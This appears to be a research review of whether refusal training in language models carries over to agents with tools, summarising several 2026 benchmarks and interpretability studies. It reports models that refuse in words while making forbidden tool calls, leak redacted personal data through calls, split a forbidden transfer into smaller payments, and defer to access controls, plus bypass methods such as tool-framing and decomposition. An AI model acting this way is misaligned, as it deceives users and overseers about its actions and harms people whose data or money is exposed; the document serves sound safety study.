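# Does output-level safety training shift risk into tools, scaffolds and downstream systems?

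## What output-level safety training covers, and three ways risk could shift

Output-level safety is training or filtering based on what an AI model says, one answer at a time. It is why a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude declines to explain how to build a bomb. The method was developed alongside products that only produced text for a person to read. Language models now also query databases, make payments and run other programs, often inside software that a different company wrote, and anyone can download and alter some of them. It is therefore unclear whether the training lowers the total risk from a model or whether the same risk reappears in places where nobody judges the answers.

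### From base model to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes mistakes. The resulting base model contains a wide range of information, including dangerous information unless somebody removed it from the data, and does not consistently answer questions or decline them.

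A model learns both habits in post-training. One technique is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, in this case good answers. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers collect requests that their policy forbids and reward the model for declining them. They also reward it for answering harmless requests in full.

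Output-level safety training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. The knowledge itself tends to stay because it is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A refusal-trained model can therefore still do most of what it declines to do.

### Filters around the model

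Developers usually sell a model as part of a system with a chat window, web access and, in most cases, filters. An input filter scores the user's request before the model answers, and an output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. Both are typically classifiers, smaller models that only sort text into allowed and forbidden.

Anthropic has published one such design in detail. Its earlier system ran separate filters on the input and the output. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past it with answers that looked innocent to the output filter, which had no access to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that scores each stretch of the answer together with the request. To save money, an inexpensive check on the model's internal activations screens every exchange and passes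 only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In a trial on live traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while the earlier one had refused 0.38%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found no single method that drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

That evidence is strong but narrow. The classifiers in these tests enforce rules about weapons of mass destruction, and those rules don't cover harms such as a fraudulent bank transfer.

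Filters also serve as a backup when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the company's layers of protection against misuse for hacking: trained refusals, then classifiers, then detection after the fact and action against abusers. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal training. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. GPT-6 Astra still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

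### Safe completions

In its original form, refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests it judges harmful and comply with the rest. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this fails. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two versions of one question about setting off fireworks. The model gave a full technical answer to the version worded like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the blunter one, although both asked for the same information. Such questions are "dual-use", meaning the answer could serve a hobbyist or an attacker, and they are common in biology and computer security. A model that must guess at intent will either refuse honest users or give details to dishonest ones.

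The remedy that Yuan and colleagues built into GPT-5 in August 2025 was to judge the answer instead. The model first learns to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines the choice. For each answer, one grader gives a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

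*r* = *h* × *s*

A response with a severe violation has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. Suppose a fully detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.7 and 1. The overview gets the higher reward, 0.7 compared with 0.5. Helpfulness can also be indirect, so a good refusal that points to a licensed professional gets some reward, while a bare "I can't help with that" gets little.

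The cleaner of OpenAI's two tests of the method compared models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. An AI model graded the answers. The safe-completion model gave safer answers than the refusal-trained model to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. Human reviewers working without OpenAI's policy rated a sample on illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

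The other test compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, and the gaps were wider. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the gaps can't be attributed entirely to the training method. In the more controlled test, safety improved modestly, but it fell slightly for malicious prompts about illicit activity. The clearest benefit of safe completions was greater usefulness at roughly the same level of safety.

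Both graders score the prompt and the model's final response. The reward formula has no separate term for actions the model takes before that response, such as moving money.

OpenAI has since widened its safety tests to cover more than the model's words. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safe-completion score covers the model's "response and actions", and separate tests cover what the model does with connected software. The company runs its safe-completion tests with the surrounding safeguards switched off, so the results are evidence about the training by itself.

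### One request in four settings

A harmless example shows where each safeguard operates. Suppose a developer has decided that its model must never book trains, and a user types, "Find a cheap train to York on Friday and book me a seat."

In a chat window, the model can only write text. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests, and if it answers one anyway, a filter can block the reply. The developer controls both safeguards. The damage from a failure is also limited, because the model can't act on what it writes. If it writes about train tickets, for example, a person still has to buy them.

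If the model is connected to a booking service, it can produce a tool call, which is structured text that makes outside software act, such as `book_seat(to="York", day="Friday")`. A language model that can make tool calls and act on what they return is an agent. It has two outputs, a sentence for the user and a command for the software, and a refusal in the sentence does not cancel the command. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP* that a reader can ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

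The developer still decides how the model behaves and which checks run on its own servers, but whoever connects the booking service decides whose payment card the model uses and whether a person must confirm each purchase. Some developers also monitor the model's actions. OpenAI, for example, runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions that automatically stop activity they flag as possibly unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review a paused action. When another company's software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the task stops.

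In the third setting, a travel firm has built the model into a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory and passes results between steps. The firm's program prompts the model first to list Friday trains, then to compare prices, then to fill in a form with a name and a seat number. No single step looks like a request to book a train. The model still has its refusal training, and the developer's filters still check each exchange if the model runs on the developer's servers, but the travel firm decides what each exchange contains.

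Someone who wants a forbidden result can deliberately split it up in the same way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that testing whether each answer is permissible on its own misses what the answers provide in combination. Detecting the combined result requires stateful monitoring, which means judging each request together with earlier ones. A developer can do that only when it can tell that the requests belong together.

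Finally, the firm might download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and change, and fine-tune it on its own booking records so that it books trains. This may weaken the model's original refusals even if nobody intends it to. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary fine-tuning, as well as the hostile kind, brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been fairly safe. Filters that came with the download are trivial to switch off, and the original developer cannot monitor the copy or recall it. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

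Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights controls that copy. The only protection that carries over well is filtering the pre-training data. A model that never saw certain material is harder to adapt to uses that depend on it, at least where developers filtered out a whole field of science. Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's API gives the user only partial control, since the developer keeps the weights and the outer filters.

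### Coverage gap, displacement and backfire

People who say that safety training "shifts" risk into tools or open models may mean any of three things, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

The mildest possibility is a coverage gap, a route to harm that a safeguard never reached. In the example, training the model to refuse leaves the booking tool exactly as open as it was before, so no risk has moved. The natural test is to give the same tools and requests to two copies of a model, one with the refusal training and one without, and count the forbidden bookings. If the counts are equal, the training did not cover the tool at all. If the trained copy makes fewer forbidden bookings but still makes some, the training covered the tool only partly. This test requires no knowledge of real attackers. Much published work comes close to this design, but it tests finished models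 without an untrained copy for comparison.

Displacement occurs when people switch to another route because a safeguard closed the first. For example, someone who meets a refusal in a chat window might turn to an agent or a downloaded model instead. To show this, a researcher needs records from before and after the restriction, and those records must show that use of the second route rose more than it would have risen anyway. Red-teaming can show that a second route is open to someone with time and skill, but it cannot supply such records, because red-teamers switch routes as part of their job.

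Displacement can also happen and still leave everybody better off. Suppose refusal training cuts forbidden bookings through chat from 100 a month to 20. If 30 of the 80 blocked bookings are then made through tools, the total still falls by 50. Counting bookings is too crude when the second route is worse for the attacker, as it often will be if the attacker has to use a less capable model. Uplift is a better measure because it captures how much more an attacker achieves with a given model than without it. Glukhov and colleagues measure risk in a similar way, by comparing how well an adversary can answer a forbidden question before and after consulting the model.

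Backfire means that the restriction raises total harm. In the same example, bookings on other routes would have to rise by more than 80. Attackers switching routes will seldom raise total harm by themselves, unless the new route is more harmful per use, for example because nobody there can detect and stop abuse. False assurance is the more likely cause. For example, a firm sees that a model refuses nearly every harmful request in published tests, concludes that it is safe, gives it a company card and drops the human check on payments. The resulting harm may not involve any displaced attackers. This mistake is easy to make because, according to a survey of 210 safety benchmarks that Cartagena and Teixeira cite, the overwhelming majority evaluate text.

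Backfire requires the most evidence of the three. A researcher would have to show that good refusal scores lead organisations to grant wider permissions or keep weaker checks than they otherwise would, and that the resulting extra harm exceeds the harm the refusals prevented. The prevented harm is harder to measure because it rarely leaves a record.

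## Models that refuse in words and act through tools

An agent can tell a user that it won't book a train while sending the command to book one. Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark to measure how often this happens. In February 2026 they ran it on six models that were then among the strongest available: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and three Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5.

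### The GAP benchmark

Each test gives the model a workplace role, such as research assistant at a law firm, and four or five mock tools that hold invented records. The six workplaces cover drug safety, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. In each, the model receives seven requests for data it must not touch. Most use role play, false authority or some other pressure to get past refusal training, and one is a direct request. The model also receives two legitimate requests, to check that the scoring doesn't flag ordinary work.

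Cartagena and Teixeira varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. A safety version also told it to verify authorisation before any tool call and to explain why it could not comply with improper requests. A tool-encouraging version told it always to call the relevant tools before responding. With repeats and other variations, there were 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 involved forbidden requests.

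A program scores each run twice. It compares the tool calls with fixed rules about forbidden actions, and it searches the model's final reply for the wording of a refusal. A reply that contains any of the planted personal data does not count as a refusal. The refuse-but-act rate follows from the two scores:

refuse-but-act rate = (runs with a refusal and a forbidden call) ÷ (runs with a refusal)

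GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs under the tool-encouraging prompt and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. The safety prompt lowered the rates to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek, but 219 runs across the six models still combined a refusal with a forbidden call.

GPT-5.2's figure is less surprising given that the program scores only the reply after the last tool call. A model that follows an instruction to call tools first may fetch some records, see what they contain and then decline to pass them on. The program counts that run the same as one where the model exports the records and claims to have refused. Of the 219 cases under the safety prompt, 167 involved exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think the model was probably not exploring in these cases, since it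 made one call and stopped. But a model that was exploring would make one call, look at the result and then refuse.

How much it matters that a refusal comes after the tool call depends on the tool. If the call made a payment or deleted data, the refusal comes too late to prevent it. If the model queried a database and then withholds the contents, less harm follows, although the query has still run. In some less excusable runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal details in its reply but put the real values, including social security numbers, into its tool calls.

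Most failures in the benchmark involved no refusal, so a firm that looked only for models that refuse and act anyway would miss them. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 84% of runs. It refused in words but made the call in 28% of runs, and in 54% it made the call and repeated planted personal data in its reply. Under the neutral prompt, all six models leaked data this way more often than they refused and acted.

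The scoring held up fairly well. An AI judge agreed with the keyword search on 97.1% of the replies it checked, and nearly all the disagreements were refusals that the search had missed. Those misses could raise or lower the refuse-but-act rate, depending on whether the model also made a forbidden call. On legitimate requests, the rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall but 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Half the prompts described only a goal without naming a tool, and this made no significant difference to the results for five of the six models.

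A larger doubt is that the mock tools return all their data whatever the query and require no login. In four of the six workplaces, any call to a data tool counts as forbidden because the tool's description warns of sensitive contents. Real systems have permissions and audit logs, which might change how a model behaves. The rates therefore measure what models attempt in a setting with few safeguards.

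### Tool avoidance

With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, while no other model did better than 33%. Most of Claude's lead came from runs where it used no tools.

| Model | Runs without a forbidden call | Runs without any tool call | Runs without a forbidden call, among those with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
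| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 14% | 11% |

Once a model started using tools, it usually made a forbidden call, whichever company had built it. The safety prompt barely changed this. Although the prompt raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, this was mainly because runs without any tool call rose from 22% to 67%. When GPT-5.2 did use a tool, it stayed within the rules 15% of the time, up from 11%. DeepSeek, for reasons nobody has explained, used tools less when the prompt encouraged tool use, and its safety score more than doubled.

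Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement. That seems too harsh. The requests in these runs are all forbidden, so making no tool call is normally the right response, and the last column of the table leaves those successes out. A fairer test would check whether the model readily calls tools when a request is harmless. If it does, its restraint on forbidden requests is selective, but if it seldom calls tools at all, its safety score is little evidence of good judgement.

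### Leaving the decision to access controls

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed least often, but in 222 of its 254 runs with forbidden calls (87%), its text acknowledged a risk and it went ahead anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira found this by using a keyword program to sort 4,972 such runs by the reasoning or reply that came with the calls.

In one run, a role-play prompt pressed Claude, acting as an infrastructure assistant, to ignore security policy. In its reasoning, Claude identified the prompt as a manipulation attempt and decided not to help bypass security. But it also reasoned that the tools had their own access controls and that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then requested four production credentials, including a database password.

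In that run, the experimenters had turned on rules that blocked the requests. They also ran the same tests without those rules, and the calls would have succeeded there. Claude had some reason to expect a check, because every system prompt in the benchmark told the model what to do if a tool call was denied. A human employee might reason the same way, and no harm would follow in a firm with working permissions. The danger is that the firm may have left its permissions loose because it expected the model to refuse.

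The 87% is rough because nobody measured the keyword program's error rate. The program put 629 of the 636 failures in the legal workplace in this category, perhaps partly because legal requests often contain words like "privilege" and "confidentiality", which it counts as signs of concern. Other models failed differently. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's forbidden calls came with a refusal or disclaimer, while DeepSeek most often complied without objection.

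### The same request with and without tools

The GAP benchmark scores words and actions in the same run, so it cannot show whether a model would have refused the request in an ordinary chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings using 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. One prompt in each group is plain chat, the second makes the same request of a model with tools, and the third adds pressure to comply. Half the groups are harmful, or 384 for each model. The tools imitate those of banks, hospitals, schools and law offices, and fixed rules again decide which calls are forbidden.

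Their main measure, conditioned divergence, resembles the refuse-but-act rate but takes the refusal and the action from separate runs:

*D* = (requests refused in chat that lead to a forbidden call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Suppose the train-booking model receives 100 forbidden requests and refuses 60 of them in chat. With the booking tool connected, it makes a forbidden booking for 15 of those 60 and for 30 of the other 40. Then *D* = 15 ÷ 60 = 25%, although the model made forbidden bookings for 45% of all requests. *D* excludes the other 30 bookings because the model had not refused those requests in chat.

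A model that refuses only 20 requests in chat and books 5 of them also has a *D* of 25%, which is why Gupta and colleagues regard the measure as unaffected by how often a model refuses. The percentage doesn't depend on the number of refusals, but the two models may have refused different kinds of request. If the second model refuses only the most blatant requests, it should be more likely to refuse them again when it has tools, so the same 25% is a worse result.

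Gupta and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Under the ordinary tool prompt, *D* ranged from 10% to 52%:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% |

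Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so a chat test alone would have missed that Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Pressure in the prompt raised Qwen's divergence to 66% and Mistral's to 35%, but made little difference to the other models. Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced every model's divergence, though unevenly. Gemma's fell from 25% with a neutral system prompt to 3%, while Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%.

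Tool avoidance affects this ranking too. Command R7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low divergence is therefore partly due to how rarely it uses tools for any request.

In some tool runs, the model declined in words but called the tool in the same turn. When a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's record without an access request, it replied that it could not and asked for the patient's ID so that it could use the proper tool. It also called that tool with an invented ID, 12345, and switched on the option to include protected health information. In another run, it wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the log contained a real call that an ordinary scaffold would have run.

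Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without executing them, so they could not observe what an invented ID would have returned, quite possibly nothing. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of tool-calling models, uses an AI judge to sort such cases. The judge applies the label "say-do gap" only to calls that carry out the harm after a verbal refusal. A call that reports the request to a compliance officer gets a different label, as does a call with empty or placeholder arguments, or one that only gathers information, which the judge marks as ambiguous. Gemma's request for patient 12345 might fall into that last group, as might some of the database queries in the GAP benchmark. Both studies probably overstate completed harm somewhat, but they show that the written refusal did not prevent a call.

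### Tools or wording?

Gupta and colleagues' matched prompts differ in wording. The tool version usually includes a request to use a named tool, while the chat version never mentions tools. This wording alone might make a model refuse less often, even if it had no tools.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences by changing only the instructions around the user's original request. It tested eight open-weight models, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, on requests from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. In plain chat, the models refused between 73% and nearly 100% of the requests.

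A system prompt that described the model as a tool-using agent, but gave it no tools, had little consistent effect on refusals, with changes ranging from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 8. When the researchers added the tools but asked for an answer in ordinary prose, refusals fell in every model, by 9 to 55 points. When they also told the model to carry out the action, refusals were 16 to 84 points lower than in plain chat. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest fall, from refusing 94% of requests in chat to 10% when told to act.

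The prose condition was flawed because its system prompt still contained an instruction to make tool calls. When Rodríguez and colleagues repeated it without that instruction, refusals still fell by 6 to 39 points, so visible tools are enough to weaken refusal in all eight models. The tools account for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the full drop, and instructions that push the model to act account for the rest.

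The one remaining difference between the conditions is how refusal was measured. An AI judge decided whether a chat reply was a refusal, while in the tool conditions a program looked for calls to the relevant functions. This could explain part of the gap, but hardly a fall from 94% to 10%.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the instructions the same and changed only whether the model had a transfer tool. Their simulated bank forbade any transfer above $1,000 and any attempt to split a larger one. Llama 3.1 70B never endorsed a violation in text. With the tool, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63% of plainly worded cases and in 85% of those that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. For example, the model cited the limit and declined when asked in chat to move $2,000, but sent two payments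 of $1,000 when it had the tool.

According to the abstract, both tested models complied perfectly in text, but one of them, Mistral 7B, gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of cases in some categories. The requests were also ordinary banking errands, and the rule existed only in the model's instructions, so a model can break it by following instructions poorly, without any failure of refusal training. The experiment is best read as supporting the narrower point that a model may state a rule correctly in chat and still break it when it has the tools to do so.

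### Why fraud fits into tool calls and hate speech does not

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, compared 1,040 pairs of harmful requests across 13 categories. One request in each pair stated its aim directly, and the other expressed the same aim as a series of tool operations. When cast as agents, all three models tested refused the tool-operation version less often. Refusal rates fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

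Models complied more than half the time with requests involving fraud and discrimination, which were among the most susceptible categories. They still refused hate speech requests at a high rate. The study's explanation is that some harms come from what a series of operations achieves, while others are in the content itself.

Suppose a developer forbids its model to book trains or write limericks. A booking can be split into harmless-looking steps, as in the travel firm's scaffold. A limerick can't be split this way, because even if the user asks the model to save the poem through a file tool, the model must write all five lines as an argument to the tool, where the forbidden text can be recognised. Fraud can be split up like the booking, because its steps are ordinary business operations put to a dishonest use.

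This implies that training that judges what a model says should carry over best to harms that consist of words, which a chat filter could already catch. The main new danger when a model gains tools is harmful actions, and the training should carry over worst to those.

Part of the measured effect may come from how the requests are worded rather than from tools. An AI judge rated almost 99% of the pairs in the expanded set as having the same meaning, but one request in a pair can still make the shared aim less obvious. A model may comply with that request because it fails to detect the aim.

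### Harm when the model makes no call

Studies that count forbidden calls treat a run without one as safe. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that this can be badly wrong. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, a tool that fetches web pages. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page, and an AI judge scored the final answer whether or not the model had fetched it. Total harm is then the sum of two parts:

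*P*(harm) = *P*(call) × *P*(harm | call) + *P*(no call) × *P*(harm | no call)

Here *P*(harm | call) is the share of harmful answers among runs in which the model fetched the page. Mistral-7B fetched it for 23 of the 296 requests, or 7.8%, and all 23 answers were harmful. In the other 273 runs it often answered from memory, and 64.5% of those runs produced a harmful answer. Its overall rate of harmful answers was therefore 0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool for 70% of requests and gave a harmful answer in 42% of all runs, always after a call. A test that counted only harm after a call would make Mistral look safer, at 8% against Llama's 42%, even though Mistral gave harmful answers more often overall.

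Mistral is an outlier. Answers without a tool call added 11 percentage points to average harm across the seven models, but only about 3 points when Mistral is excluded. Mistral still shows that a low rate of tool calls doesn't guarantee safety. A model can give a harmful answer without calling a tool, just as it can refuse in words and still make the call.

Nawal and colleagues also ran a check that the GAP benchmark needed, testing whether models avoid tools even when a request is harmless. They gave the models the same web addresses with a harmless request to summarise the page. Every model called the tool at least 95% of the time, compared with 8% to 90% for the harmful requests. Three closed models showed a similar contrast. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a different model, but Haiku's result makes it more plausible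 that Sonnet's restraint was also selective.

The contrast suggests that models' reluctance to help with harmful requests partly extends to tool calls. How much refusal training contributes to this remains unclear without a copy of each model that never had that training.

When the seven models in the study fetched a page for a harmful request, 33.6% of those turns also contained a written refusal. Because the refusal came in the same turn as the call, the model could not have been reacting to the page's contents. The figure is a share of calls, not of refusals, so it is not a refuse-but-act rate. It ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 47% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Fetching a page does no damage in itself, but these contradictions would matter more with a tool that sends money.

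### Larger and newer models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from small open-weight models, which researchers can run cheaply and inspect. The GAP benchmark covers stronger models, but OpenAI has released several successors to GPT-5.2, which GAP tested. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the models harmful requests that came with an image, first without tools and then with four tools for examining the image, including ones that zoom in or read printed text.

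All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse when they had tools, but the increases were modest, between 2.3 and 12.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 25.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 27.1% to 31.4%. Prompt wording doesn't explain the rise. On the five closed models, tools added about 4 points with either a short or a more structured prompt, while changing the prompt alone made almost no difference.

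Comparing these few points with GPT-5.2's 79.3% does not show that newer models have largely solved the problem. Takehi and colleagues judged only the final text, and their tools could do nothing worse than enlarge or process a picture. The 79.3% is a share of refusals from runs in which the system prompt pressed the model to use its tools.

The increase was larger in Agentic Vision, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that examines images with built-in tools. The experimenters could not control which tools it used. It failed to refuse 48.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version.

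## Why refusals weaken around tools, and whether more training fixes it

Rodríguez and colleagues found that showing a model a list of tools makes it refuse less often, even when the user asks only for a written answer. Researchers have looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. If tools weaken an internal signal that leads to refusals, researchers should be able to measure the drop in the activations, and restoring the signal should restore the refusals.

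### The refusal direction

Most of this work uses a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). A researcher runs a chat model on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts, and records its activations after the request ends but before the answer begins. At any one layer, each prompt produces a list of numbers, thousands of them in most current models. If *a* is the average list for the harmful prompts and *b* is the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is the difference:

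*v* = *a* − *b*

The researcher repeats this for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then keeps the direction that works best on a separate set of prompts. In the original study, erasing this direction from a chat model's activations suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

To score a new request, the researcher projects its activations *x* onto the direction, which measures how far along it they lie:

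refusal score = (*x* · *v*) ÷ |*v*|

Here *x* · *v* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 6) for forbidden train bookings and (2, 2) for timetable questions. Then *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new request with activations (4, 5) scores (4 × 3 + 5 × 4) ÷ 5 = 6.4. An average forbidden booking scores 7.8 and an average timetable question 2.8, so the new request's score is closer to that of a forbidden booking.

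### Tool specifications

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, used this score to find out which part of an agent's prompt weakens refusals. They took 400 harmful requests from a benchmark of tool-use scenarios and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make each one harmless with as few changes as possible. They computed refusal directions from 70% of the harmful-harmless pairs and tested them on the rest.

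Llama 3.1 8B received each request in two forms. The chat form contained only the model's default system prompt and the request. The agent form added a description of the agent's role, instructions for calling tools, and each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The model refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat form and 3% in agent form.

Pan and colleagues then measured how well the refusal score separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Llama's AUROC was 0.927 for chat prompts but fell to 0.740 when the researchers applied the same direction to agent prompts.

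A new direction computed from the agent prompts separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.834. The two kinds of request therefore still differed inside an agent that refused almost nothing, but partly along a different direction than in chat. AUROC can miss part of the change because it only compares requests with one another. If tools lowered every score equally, AUROC would stay the same even if no request still scored high enough to produce a refusal.

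To locate the cause, Pan and colleagues added the parts of the agent prompt one at a time and scored every version with the chat direction. They also tried two altered forms of the tool specifications, and a chat prompt padded to the length of the full agent prompt:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the agent prompt's length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
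| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions also added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications also added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, with specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, with specifications in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool specifications caused most of the loss, and the padded chat prompt shows that length alone can't explain it. Pan and colleagues put the average loss from specifications at 0.136, but they measure from plain chat, so their figure includes the smaller loss from the instructions. Without that part, specifications account for about four-fifths of the total loss in Llama and about two-thirds in the other two models.

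The last two rows separate a specification's format from its meaning. Software normally describes tools to a model in a schema, a nested format with a labelled field for each property. For the train-booking tool, part of it might look like this:

`{"name": "book_seat", "parameters": {"to": {"type": "string"}, "day": {"type": "string"}}}`

The plain-text version would be `book_seat(to, day)`, followed by a line on what the tool does and one on each input. It has the same meaning without the brackets and field labels. Rewriting the specifications this way restored at least three-quarters of the separation lost in each model. In the opposite test, the researchers kept the schema but replaced its words with invented ones, so it no longer described any usable tool. Separation hardly improved, and in Qwen it got slightly worse. The format therefore mattered more than what the tools could do.

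Pan and colleagues suggest that refusals may weaken around tools because models learn to treat tool schemas as a cue to act. During tool training, a model repeatedly sees schemas in examples where the right response is a tool call. They did not test this explanation. One test would be to compare a model before and after its tool training.

They tested whether the format affects behaviour as well as scores. They computed the average change in Llama's activations when the same specification goes from plain text to schema. For harmful requests, this change pointed away from the refusal direction at every layer. They then subtracted it from the activations while the model answered, without changing the prompt. At moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, harmful calls nearly disappeared, but mainly because 77.5% of the outputs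 were malformed.

This is fairly good evidence that the format contributes to harmful calls in Llama 3.1 8B. It would be stronger if the researchers had also subtracted a random change of the same size and reported how the intervention affected harmless tool use. The effect may also be much smaller in commercial models. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard in which the model first judges each request against plain-text specifications. Judging from plain text instead of schemas raised refusals by 66 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Qwen3-8B, but by only 9 in Gemini 3.1 Flash, and it lowered them by 9 in GPT-5.4-mini.

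### Putting the signal back

If a weakened refusal signal lets forbidden calls through, restoring it should stop them. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the five open-weight models whose chat refusals they had compared with their tool calls. They computed each model's refusal direction from chat prompts, then measured activations along it for the matching prompts with tools. The signal was weaker with tools in four models and about the same in Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted a forbidden call (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86).

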